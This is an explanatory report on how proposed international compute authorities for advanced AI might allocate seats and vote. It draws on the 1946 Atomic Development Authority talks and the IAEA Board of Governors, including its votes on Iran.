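# Governing Bodies and Voting Rules in Proposed International Compute Authorities

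## What would an international compute authority have to decide?

An international compute authority is a proposed body, founded by treaty, that would license, monitor, pool or own large amounts of the computing power used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No such body exists, but researchers and campaign groups have published designs for one since 2023. Most of them fear that AI more capable than today's could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, and some of their designs would stop the most advanced AI development until it can proceed safely. The body would belong to states that do not trust one another, so every design needs rules on who gets a seat, how to count the votes and who can block a decision.

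### Why computing power

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is the easiest of the three to govern. Anyone who has a copy of some data or an algorithm can make another, but compute comes from physical chips, which a government can keep from a user far more easily. Very few firms can make these chips, and a large cluster is hard to hide because thousands of chips in one data centre draw a great deal of electricity. Regulators can also measure computation by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that a chip performs.

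A few companies dominate the supply chain for leading AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the logic wafers and also joins logic to memory in the finished package, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, as Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). The nuclear trade has more suppliers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) counted between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods on the international nuclear export-control list, compared with one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip chain. Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end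 of 2025.

The count of frontier AI chips by owner is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million have Chinese owners, and about 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners.

Most designs set a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer needs permission to train a system or may not train it at all. Such controls limit training much more effectively than use. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Deleting a dangerous model afterwards would not reassure rival states, because they could not verify that no copy survives. An authority therefore has to decide before the training run starts, and even a correct decision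 would have little value if it came six months late.

Sastry and colleagues write that the risks of governing AI through compute include concentration of power, threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. A body that can deny chips to a country has power over that country's economy, which alone gives governments reason to care about its voting rules.

### The organs and their decisions

International organisations tend to have the same three bodies. The plenary is the assembly of all member states. The governing board is a smaller group of states that takes most decisions between plenary meetings. The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a director-general, who carry out the decisions.

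States that set up an international compute authority can give up control in two ways. They pool authority when they agree to decide by vote and accept that they may lose. They delegate authority when they hand a task to the secretariat. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) measured both across 72 organisations and found almost no correlation between them (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, decides by simple majority and leaves its staff little beyond secretarial work. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, but governments keep a veto over final decisions. A compute authority would face the same choice for each task. For example, the board could vote on every inspection, or the director-general could order inspections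 alone.

Like other international organizations, an international compute authority would have to admit members, appoint a head and adopt a budget, and any of these decisions can be contentious. It would also have to make five decisions specific to compute.

An international compute authority would have to revise the training threshold often, because algorithms improve and the same number of FLOP can train a more capable system each year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals whose starting thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. One draft treaty has its members meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while other researchers want it revised every couple of months.

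The authority might have to approve individual training runs. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten catalogued require an authority's permission in advance. Belfield suggests that developers submit to national regulators a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear plant operators do. An international board could ask for the same.

The authority would have to order inspections. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a site on suspicion of a violation. If the inspectors find evidence of one, or are refused entry, the authority must decide whether a member has broken the rules. If the treaty imposes a pause on advanced AI, someone also has to decide when it ends.

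These decisions differ greatly in urgency, so a single voting rule is unlikely to suit them all. Setting a threshold can wait for the annual meeting, but a developer with an idle data centre will want an answer within weeks, and an inspection of a suspect site may be worthless if it is delayed by a few days.

### One motion, ten states

Suppose a developer wants to train a system using 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the treaty requires approval from a governing board of ten states before the run can start. Five states think the run is safe and vote yes, two think it is dangerous and vote no, and three abstain because they do not trust the evidence either way.

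A simple majority means more than half of the votes cast, so the motion passes five to two. A qualified majority requires a set share above one half. If that share is two thirds of the votes cast, the motion still passes, since five out of seven is 71%.

A voting rule needs a base as well as a fraction. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, frames this as the question "a majority of what?" If the base is all ten members, whether or not they vote, a bare majority takes six votes, so the motion fails with five and each abstention has the effect of a vote against. In Vermeule's example, a body of 100 splits 40 in favour, 20 against and 40 not voting. The measure wins two thirds of the votes cast but not a majority of the membership, so changing the base matters more here than raising the fraction from one half to two thirds. He also points out that counting all members lets a member help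 to defeat a motion without openly opposing it. On a compute board, a government that did not want to offend the developer's home state could abstain.

Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member objects. The two objections therefore defeat the motion, and the abstentions have no effect. Consensus in effect gives every member a veto, the power to stop a decision alone. A treaty can also reserve the veto for a few named states. If either opponent holds a veto, the run is blocked. Otherwise, the ordinary vote count decides.

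Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, for example by money paid in, population or compute. If the two opponents are the largest contributors and together hold 45 of 100 votes, while the five supporters share 35 and the abstainers 20, the motion now loses, 35 to 45. Combining weighted votes with a high threshold can also create a veto that isn't written into the treaty. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, gives the example of the International Monetary Fund, where changes to members' quotas need 85% of the weighted votes and the United States alone has enough to block them.

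Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, judge all the major voting systems unsatisfactory. They blame the intellectual difficulty of the problem more than the great powers, because a rule should let a group decide efficiently and also protect members from exploitation, and these aims conflict. A higher voting threshold makes it harder to outvote a state against its interests, but it also slows decisions. Forethought reports that in a sample of 266 organisations from the decades after the Second World War, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Small organisations and those dealing with security tended to use unanimity. A compute authority would deal with security but would not be small if it aimed at global membership, so the pattern doesn't clearly predict which rule it would use.

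### What happens when the vote fails

So far, a failed motion has meant that the run does not happen. That default comes from the treaty text, not the voting rule. Suppose the treaty instead lets developers train whatever they like unless the board forbids it. The ten states hold the same opinions as before, but they now vote on a motion to forbid the run. Two vote yes, five vote no and three abstain.

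| Voting rule | Needed to pass | Run banned unless the board approves | Run allowed unless the board forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes cast | 4 of 7 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Two thirds of votes cast | 5 of 7 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Majority of all members | 6 of 10 | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| Two thirds of all members | 7 of 10 | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| Consensus | No objection | Blocked | Goes ahead |
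| Simple majority, with a veto for one opponent of the run | 4 of 7 and no veto | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| Weighted votes (35 for the run, 45 against), majority of votes cast | 41 of 80 | Blocked | Blocked |

In four of the seven rows, the default outcome (whatever remains in force when a vote fails) determines the result, rather than the opinions of the ten states.

A board can err by permitting something dangerous or by forbidding something safe. People who expect advanced AI to threaten human survival believe nobody would recover from the first error. The second also does harm, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concedes that the halt it proposes would forgo beneficial uses of AI. Whether a high voting threshold is cautious depends on whether activities are forbidden or allowed by default.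 If the board must vote to approve an activity, a high threshold guards against permitting something dangerous. If it must vote to prohibit one, the same threshold makes that error more likely, though it guards against forbidding something safe.

The default outcome sets a burden of proof, and writers on AI treaties already disagree about where that burden should lie. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who looks for tests strong enough to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. A default outcome builds one of these positions into the procedure and applies it whenever the board is deadlocked.

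For several other decisions, the natural default is to let states carry on. If a motion to inspect fails, no inspection takes place. If a motion to find a breach fails, the accused state can continue its activities. Without a budget or a director-general, there may be no inspectors to send. But deadlock over ending a pause could keep restrictions in place. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that lasts until superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, can be developed safely, which they think could take decades. Deadlock would prolong the halt if ending it required a vote, but would end it if the treaty set an expiry date and required a vote to renew.

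Deadlock is a particular problem for the compute threshold, because a threshold left unchanged becomes steadily more permissive even though no state has voted for that. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a board deadlocks for two years over a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers staying just under it could build systems that once took 9 times as much compute on the slow estimate, and 3,600 times as much on the fast one. The research restrictions in his plan would slow this decline if they held. A treaty could also counter it by lowering the threshold every year unless the board votes to keep it.

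The International Maritime Organization offers a precedent for reversing a default. Amendments to shipping conventions used to wait until two thirds of the members had ratified them, which became harder as the organization grew. Since 1972, Hooghe and Marks note, it has routinely presumed that a state consents unless the state objects within a set time.

### The designs

This comparison includes two atomic bodies that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats as precedents for AI. The Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946, would have owned or managed the world's dangerous atomic materials and plants. The existing International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil proposed a treaty to cap training compute worldwide and a single multinational consortium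 to train models above the cap. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would allow only a joint laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, combines an oversight body, the International AI Safety Commission, with a joint research unit called GUARD. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training from 10²² FLOP upwards.

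## How was the atomic authority of 1946 to be governed?

American officials proposed the Atomic Development Authority in 1946, and delegates at the United Nations argued about it until 1948, but it was never created. They worked out its powers in great detail but gave much less attention to who would sit on its board and how the board would vote.

The talks took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up on 24 January 1946 to find ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. The Commission was a negotiating body, separate from the Authority under discussion. Its twelve members were Canada and the eleven states then on the Security Council (Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States). According to its *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the Commission took all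 its decisions by a majority of its members. Seven states therefore had to vote in favour, and no state had a veto.

In the Security Council, by contrast, any of the five permanent members (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) could block a decision alone, except on procedural questions. The Commission reported to the Council, so the Soviet Union could veto a plan there even after a majority of the Commission had approved it.

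### The first American texts

In March 1946, five consultants under David Lilienthal worked out the idea of the Authority for the State Department in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The report is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official on the committee that directed the consultants. It proposed putting dangerous work, such as making material for bombs, in international hands and leaving the rest to nations and private firms. The consultants deliberately did not settle how the Authority would be organised. They wrote that definitive answers would be premature because only answers reached through international discussion would have any validity.

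Their chapter on organisation therefore specifies no governing board, voting rule or method for appointing a head. It does suggest that some organ of the United Nations, "perhaps the Security Council itself", should oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies, through budgets and investigations.

The consultants also foresaw that the line between dangerous and safe activities would have to move as knowledge grew, and that deciding to move it would cause trouble. They expected some changes to need the approval of individual nations, others to need only that of a UN organ, and the rest to be made by the Authority's administrators alone, but they did not say which changes belonged in which group. A compute authority would face much the same problem each time it revised its training threshold.

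Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented his government's plan at the Commission's first meeting on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) lists fourteen measures on subjects such as raw materials, production plants, inspection and research on explosives. None of them concerns a governing board. Baruch offered the speech as a basis for beginning discussion, so the gap is not surprising, but the later papers did not fill it.

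### A board made of headings

In July the detailed work of the UN Atomic Energy Commission went to a sub-committee under Herbert Evatt of Australia. The American delegation gave the sub-committee three memoranda, which the Commission later annexed to its report. The first, dated 2 July, outlines a charter for the Authority. Its section on a governing board consists of six headings with no text under them: composition and qualifications, method of nomination and selection, terms of office, voting procedure, powers and duties, and compensation. The memorandum has eight paragraphs on the Authority's powers, which range from owning the world's uranium to doing all research on atomic explosives.

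| Matter | What the American texts of March to July 1946 provide | What they leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every state that signs the treaty | Terms for states outside the United Nations |
| Governing board | Headings only | Size, distribution of seats, selection, length of term |
| Voting on the board | A heading only | The majority needed, and a majority of what |
| Head | Headings for "executive officers" | Number, titles, appointment, powers |
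| Staff | International recruitment, with much weight to national distribution (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*); proven competence, and international "so far as possible" (Baruch) | Any country's share of posts |
| Budget | A possible role for the General Assembly | The method of financing |
| Security Council | The Authority reports to it and certifies serious violations | How the Authority would vote to certify one |

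The third American memorandum, of 12 July, comes closest to a theory of how the Authority should make decisions. It divides them into three classes. On administrative matters, the Authority's decisions would be final. On other matters too small to threaten peace, a state could ask for a review, possibly by a special board, and the Security Council would enforce the outcome. Serious offences that threatened peace would go to the Security Council itself. Any other organ considering one of the Authority's decisions should accept it unless it was clearly erroneous or beyond the Authority's powers.

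The delegation justified this deference by describing the Authority as essentially non-political and its staff as "presumably" of high calibre. This was a large assumption, since the composition of both the Authority's board and the review board was unspecified.

### The veto over punishment

Under the Baruch Plan, no veto would protect a state from punishment if it broke its promise not to develop or use atomic energy for destruction. Baruch said he was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem". Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could penalise a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so a permanent member that built a bomb in secret could block its own punishment. Baruch also estimated that a country which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time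 for debate.

In the July memoranda, the Americans proposed that the Authority certify serious violations to the Security Council. They argued that the matter would then be essentially procedural, and so not subject to the veto. As a second way around the veto, they wanted the atomic treaty to count certain preparations for atomic attack as an "armed attack" under Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves each state's right to defend itself against one. A veto could then have stopped the Council from acting, but other states could still have gone to war without its approval.

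Evatt supported the American position and went further, arguing that the Council should not run the Authority either. Part of his case was legal. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had described the new agency as one of the "subsidiary agencies" of the United Nations. According to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Evatt replied that a subsidiary organ can have no more power than its parent, and that the Council's powers, which concern aggression, did not extend to matters such as the industrial use of atomic energy. The Authority therefore needed its own treaty. He also argued on political grounds that if the Council administered the controls, each permanent member could use its veto to exempt itself, or any other country, from a particular control.

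France took a position in between. It proposed that the General Assembly create a special authority to administer controls and report breaches to the Security Council, but it wanted the Council alone to take decisions in the interest of peace. The French paper does not mention removing the veto from those decisions.

### Votes inside the Authority

None of this settles how the Authority's own board would vote on a licence, a budget or an inspection. Later summaries confuse the board's voting rules with the question of the veto. One, in an online archive kept by the rights organisation ICAAD, describes the American offer as an agency "in which no nation would wield a veto", though Baruch's speech mentions the veto only in connection with punishment. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) describes the UN Commission as the Authority's central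 body, with decisions by majority vote. The Commission did vote by majority, but neither Baruch's speech nor the July memoranda give it that role in the Authority.

The rule against vetoes inside the Authority came from others. On 8 July Evatt wrote that the agency's procedure should allow no veto, because a veto would amount to a right to claim exemption from the common rules. Mexico then proposed similar wording for the Commission's first report. One paragraph of the final text bars governments from vetoing the agency's performance of its treaty duties, or obstructing control or inspection by a veto or in any other way. A separate paragraph on punishment denies a wilful violator any legal right, "by 'veto' or otherwise", to escape the consequences.

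On 30 December the working committee told the Commission that it had failed to agree on either of these paragraphs, although the text suggests more consensus. The Soviet representative had not taken part in discussing the draft, so at least one of the other eleven states must have objected.

The only settled point about voting in daily management was therefore that no state acting alone could stop an inspection. A simple majority would meet that requirement, as would a two-thirds majority of all members, or weighted votes if no state had enough to block a decision alone. The UN Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged the gap and listed the agency's organisation, financing and staffing among the questions it still had to study.

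Baruch's proposal on punishment made this omission more serious. If no permanent member can block the Security Council, the decisive step is the Authority's earlier certification that a state has committed a violation. The board, or perhaps the director, would then hold much of the power that the veto had given the permanent members. The texts do not specify which of them would sign the certificate or how many votes it would take. The stakes could have been higher still because, according to the Australian Delegation, United Nations, the Americans had left open whether the Authority might make and stockpile atomic weapons itself.

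The 1946 texts come close to giving a voting threshold for one important decision, when to move from one stage of the plan to the next. The United States would give up information and national control as each stage arrived. The Commission recommended that it supervise the transition and make this decision itself. Under its existing rules, seven of twelve votes would have been enough.

The Commission adopted its first report at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Its second report, in September 1947, described the agency's functions in more detail and passed by ten votes to one, with the Soviet Union against and Poland abstaining. The third, in May 1948, passed by nine votes to two, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine against. In it, the Commission declared the talks deadlocked and recommended suspending them. In June 1948 the Soviet Union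 vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the three reports. A New Zealand parliamentary paper of 1949, held by the National Library of New Zealand, notes that the Commission never tried in its reports to define the exact relationship between the control authority and the Security Council.

### The Soviet case against a majority

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, offered an alternative on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. *501.BC Atomic/6–2246* (Smith, 1946), a telegram sent that month from the American embassy in Moscow, described it as an international agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. This convention did not depend on an Authority, so it raised no question about a board. After hearing Gromyko's questions on 5 July, the Australians still thought the Soviet Union envisaged some form of international control.

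At the last meeting of Evatt's sub-committee, Gromyko raised two objections to the American design. He could not accept a body independent of the Security Council, and he could not accept giving that body important questions that belonged to the Council. If the delegates drafted the treaty in line with the Charter, he argued, the veto would not be a problem, since it arose only when the Council took important decisions. Evatt answered that the Council was not made to handle quotas, prices and routine administration. He also doubted that countries with the necessary raw materials would part with them under a system that allowed vetoes.

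The other objection was that the Soviet Union would be outvoted. Gromyko told the Security Council on 5 March 1947 that he predicted a majority in the control organ that might take one-sided decisions and on whose goodwill the Soviet people could not count. Nuremberg Media includes majority voting, with the majority clearly belonging to the United States, in the background to his rejection of the plan on 24 July 1946. However, that account is a retrospective that confuses the Commission with the Authority, so it is weak evidence for what he said that day.

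The Commission's votes give a rough idea of how different voting rules would have worked on an Authority board with the same twelve members. The ten states that supported the first report could have reached a simple majority of seven, a two-thirds majority of eight, or even a threshold of ten without the Soviet Union and Poland. Those two could have blocked a decision together only if it required eleven votes, which is nearly unanimity. An ordinary qualified majority therefore could not have met the Soviet objection on such a board.

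The ten and the Soviet Union could still agree on facts and on the order of work. In September 1946 the Commission's scientific committee unanimously adopted a report that found no technical reason why control should be impossible, although the Soviet member added that the available information was limited and incomplete. In October a committee of all twelve states unanimously accepted a Canadian proposal to study safeguards at each stage of production. An operating Authority would have handled many technical matters like these, but the Soviet Union was worried about the Authority's other decisions.

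The American memoranda contain no direct answer to the objection about numbers. Their main argument was that no state had to sign the treaty, so one that chose to sign could hardly complain when the others held it to its word. The Americans also promised that the Authority would report often and in detail, and that accredited representatives of the member states could inspect its plants, property and records.

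This is a reasonable defence of punishing a state for breaking a rule it accepted, but a weaker one of majority rule on a board with wide discretion. Under the first memorandum, the Authority could decide that further activities were dangerous and take over their management. It would also apply prices and quotas to the sale or lease of atomic materials. A government that signed would be agreeing in advance to the decisions of a board whose members it could not predict. It also could not be sure that it would be able to withdraw, because the American list of treaty clauses includes signature, ratification, entry into force and amendment but not withdrawal.

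It is hard to tell how much a better voting rule would have achieved, because the Soviet Union might have refused to join under any distribution of seats. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, paid careful attention to their side's position at the United Nations but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

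### How far 1946 is a model

Ho and colleagues treat the Authority as a precedent for governing AI, and it offers an unusually complete model of powers. The American memoranda describe most of the functions that a compute authority would need to own or license hardware. They also include a plan to spread dangerous plants among several countries so that no country would gain much by seizing the plants in its territory.

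Some of the governance is worth copying too. A routine licence and a threat to peace need different procedures, and the three classes of decision provide them. The test for review, under which the Authority's decisions stand unless it has clearly erred or exceeded its powers, would stop a losing state from reopening every technical judgement. The Commission also recommended that the system take effect only after the states necessary to its success had ratified the treaty. Each of those states can therefore prevent the authority from being created but has no veto once it is operating, so a government that expects to be in the minority may prefer to refuse ratification.

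The texts do not describe a working board. The better precedent for a board is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded a decade later, which has one with written rules. In the earlier example of ten states voting on a training run, the Commission's report of December 1946 would rule out consensus and give neither opponent a veto. It would leave open whether the board counts only the votes cast or all its members, and the result depends on which it counts. The Commission counted all its members in its own votes, but did not recommend that rule for the Authority.

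## How does the IAEA Board fill its seats and take its decisions?

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 and gave it far less power than the Atomic Development Authority would have had. It mainly applies safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections meant to show that nobody is diverting civil nuclear material to weapons.

The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, sets out the agency's rules. All members meet once a year in the General Conference, which is the plenary. The governing board is the Board of Governors, which currently has 35 member states.

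### Thirty-five seats

Article VI of the Statute gives states two routes onto the Board. One is designation by the outgoing Board, which must take place each year at least sixty days before the General Conference. The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that includes producing source materials such as uranium. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas, and the Board adds the most advanced member from any area that has none of the ten. There are currently 13 designated seats, the first ten plus three added in this way.

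The General Conference elects the other 22 members, mostly by regional quota.

| Area | Elected seats |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 |
| Western Europe | 4 |
| Africa | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |
| Far East | 1 |
| North America | 0 |
| Shared by Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and Far East | 1 |
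| Shared by Africa, Middle East and South Asia, and South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |

Article VI does not fix the Board's size at 35. If the ten leading states all came from two areas, the Board would have to add one state from each of the other six, bringing it to 38 members.

A designated state serves for one year and an elected state for two, but a designated seat is more valuable because the outgoing Board can designate the same state every year, while a state that has held one of the twenty regional seats must sit out the next term. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, the United States remarked in 1969 that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members".

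The method is also circular, because states help make the designations that benefit them. A Preparatory Commission of 18 states made the designations for the first Board. It chose Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States as the most advanced, and Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan for their areas. The Statute had guaranteed nine of these ten a seat on the Commission. Any compute authority that copied Article VI would need to decide who makes the first designations, and the effects of that choice could last for decades.

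### Advanced by what measure?

The Statute does not define "most advanced", and states have argued about its meaning since before the agency existed. During the drafting, Egypt wanted countries that claimed to be superior in atomic energy to prove it. Belgium, then one of the main producers of source material, said that producers were entitled to seats. By 1969 it preferred to count installed nuclear power capacity and fuel-cycle activity. Pakistan argued that if the Board had to have permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. In 1982 Spain proposed ranking states by nuclear generating capacity, using figures the agency had verified. Outsiders could have checked that ranking, but members did not adopt the proposal.

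The same dispute would arise over AI. Suppose a compute authority copied Article VI and replaced atomic technology with AI chips and models. Nobody has proposed the following list, and the judgements behind it are rough.

| Area | Among the ten most advanced | Added for its area |
|---|---|---|
| North America | United States, Canada | |
| Western Europe | Netherlands, United Kingdom, France, Germany | |
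| Far East | China, Japan, South Korea | |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | | Singapore |
| Eastern Europe | | Russia |
| Latin America | | Brazil |
| Africa | | South Africa |

The United States and China would qualify on any measure. South Korea makes memory for AI chips, the Netherlands has ASML, and Japan and Germany supply tools and parts to chip factories. The United Kingdom, France and Canada qualify mainly because of their model developers. India's place is the most doubtful of the ten, since the United Arab Emirates has also trained large models.

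This would make 14 designated states and a Board of 36. The IAEA Board designated twelve states in 1973, and China joined them in 1984. Compared with those 13, the Netherlands, South Korea and Singapore would gain seats, and Italy and Australia would lose them. Russia would keep a seat, but as the leading state in Eastern Europe rather than as one of the ten.

The list depends on the measure used. If only models counted, the Netherlands would drop out and the United Arab Emirates would probably come in. If only chip production counted, Canada and France would be hard to justify, and Malaysia, which packages and tests chips, could challenge Singapore for its place.

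A board chosen for technical advancement could easily lack Taiwan, where most of the hardware originates. TSMC fabricates the leading AI chips there, so Taiwan would rank near the top on chips alone. But the IAEA admits only states, and China claims Taiwan as part of its territory. The Statute does allow states outside the United Nations to join if the Board recommends them and the General Conference approves. The government in Taipei sat on the Board once, as the "China" elected for the Far East in 1963, two decades before the People's Republic joined.

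### The enlargement that never took effect

The Board has grown more slowly than the agency's membership. It had 23 seats for 60 members in 1957 and 34 seats for 103 members in 1973. African candidates repeatedly failed to win the elected seats that were not reserved for a region, and in 1961 the Board responded by inviting two African states to take part without a vote. Some members called this "second-class membership". By 1977 Africa had 25 of the 109 members (about 23%) but only about 15% of the seats.

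In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected seats, and the argument over elected seats lasted 22 years. In 1984, while it was still going on, the Board agreed unanimously and without discussion to add a designated seat for China. China took the seat that year, although the amendment did not enter into force until several years later. Adding a seat for one powerful newcomer was evidently much easier than changing the balance between regions.

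In 1999, the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board. According to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*, it would raise the number of seats from 35 to 43, but it is not in force because too few members have accepted it. Mayhew confirms that it was still not in force in 2026.

Amending the Statute requires two thirds of the votes cast at the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two thirds of all members. By 2005 the amendment to Article VI had only 42 acceptances. More still arrive occasionally, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists Belgium in 2022 and Burkina Faso in 2024. Because the threshold is a share of all members, a government that never completes the paperwork has the same effect as one that objects. Each new member can also raise the number of acceptances required.

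Another obstacle is that members must agree on a list that places every state in one of the areas, including some states that currently belong to none. The amendment (text in IAEA, 2001) requires 90% of those present and voting to adopt the list. If all 35 members of the Board voted, four could block it there.

Quotas written into a treaty would therefore be a risky way for a compute authority to keep up with an industry that changes every few months. Designated seats are more flexible because the outgoing Board can change its choices every year without an amendment, though it has less incentive to do so when its own members would lose their seats.

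### Majority rule and the habit of consensus

Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions need a majority of those present and voting. Setting the amount of the budget takes a two-thirds majority, and the Board can decide by simple majority to require two thirds for other questions. At least two thirds of the Board, 24 of 35 states, must be present. A state loses its vote if its unpaid contributions reach the amount due for the previous two years, unless the General Conference lets it vote.

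Under the IAEA's rule, abstentions do not count as votes, so the motion in the earlier example of ten states deciding on a training run would pass by five votes to two.

If everyone votes, the 22 elected states can outvote the 13 designated ones on an ordinary question. But 13 is more than a third of 35, so the designated states could jointly block a budget. In 1985 Belgium supported a Spanish plan for a Board of 44 partly because it kept a "blocking third". Belgium thought no reform could succeed without one.

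The Board usually looks for a text to which nobody objects, a practice diplomats call the "Vienna spirit". The Statute does not require this, and members can get around it. Mayhew's history describes how, in 1970, after nine meetings without consensus, the Board sent five rival plans for its own enlargement to the General Conference without recommending any of them. The Conference then voted, and the most popular plan passed by 54 to 9 with 13 abstentions.

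After 1977 the members did not vote on enlarging the Board. By 1980 the original plan for five more seats had still not been put to a vote, and in 1982 the chairman reported that no formula could win general support. Senegal had already reminded those who insisted on unanimity that the previous enlargement had passed by a vote. The United States and Canada opposed a larger Board, and waiting for consensus let them and other sceptics keep the existing one without having to win a vote. They might have won anyway, since an amendment needs a two-thirds majority and then ratification.

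Seeking consensus makes sense for an agency that depends on its members to admit inspectors, because a state that has accepted a decision is more likely to carry it out. Consensus works less well when a state is accused, because that state or its allies can always object. In such cases the Board has been willing to vote.

### Choosing the director-general

The Board appoints the director-general for four years, and the General Conference must approve the choice. The director-general appoints the staff but remains under the Board's authority and control. Neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

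The Statute does not require a two-thirds majority to appoint the Director General, but the Board has chosen to require one. In July 2009, after several inconclusive ballots, Yukiya Amano of Japan won by 23 votes to 11. He reached two thirds only because one of the Board's 35 members abstained, which lowered the threshold from 24 votes to 23.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

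Article XII of the Statute sets out how the agency should handle a breach. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it must call on the state to remedy it at once. It must also report the breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for supplied materials back. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it.

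The Statute thus settles a question left open in 1946, when nobody specified how many votes the Authority would need to certify a violation. At the IAEA, a majority of those voting is enough. But the Statute does not achieve the American plan's other aim, Baruch's demand that no country could veto punishment. The IAEA Board reports violations to the Security Council, where each permanent member can still block sanctions.

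Article XII sets no deadline for reporting a breach to the Security Council. The Board has voted separately on finding a breach and on reporting it, and has let months pass between the two votes.

### The votes on Iran

Iran is the main test of these rules. The Board held the two votes of 2026 behind closed doors, and the counts come from anonymous diplomats cited in the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

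| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 0 | Finds Iran in non-compliance, postpones the report |
| February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | 0 | Reports Iran to the Security Council |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | Finds Iran in non-compliance again |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 | Demands information on enriched uranium |
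| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 | Demands information and access, threatens a report |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | Reports Iran to the Security Council |

In September 2005 the Board delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council to leave time for diplomacy. It voted to make the report in February 2006, and China and Russia, which had abstained in September, voted in favour. The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities. When Iran refused, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, which it suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal and which returned in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

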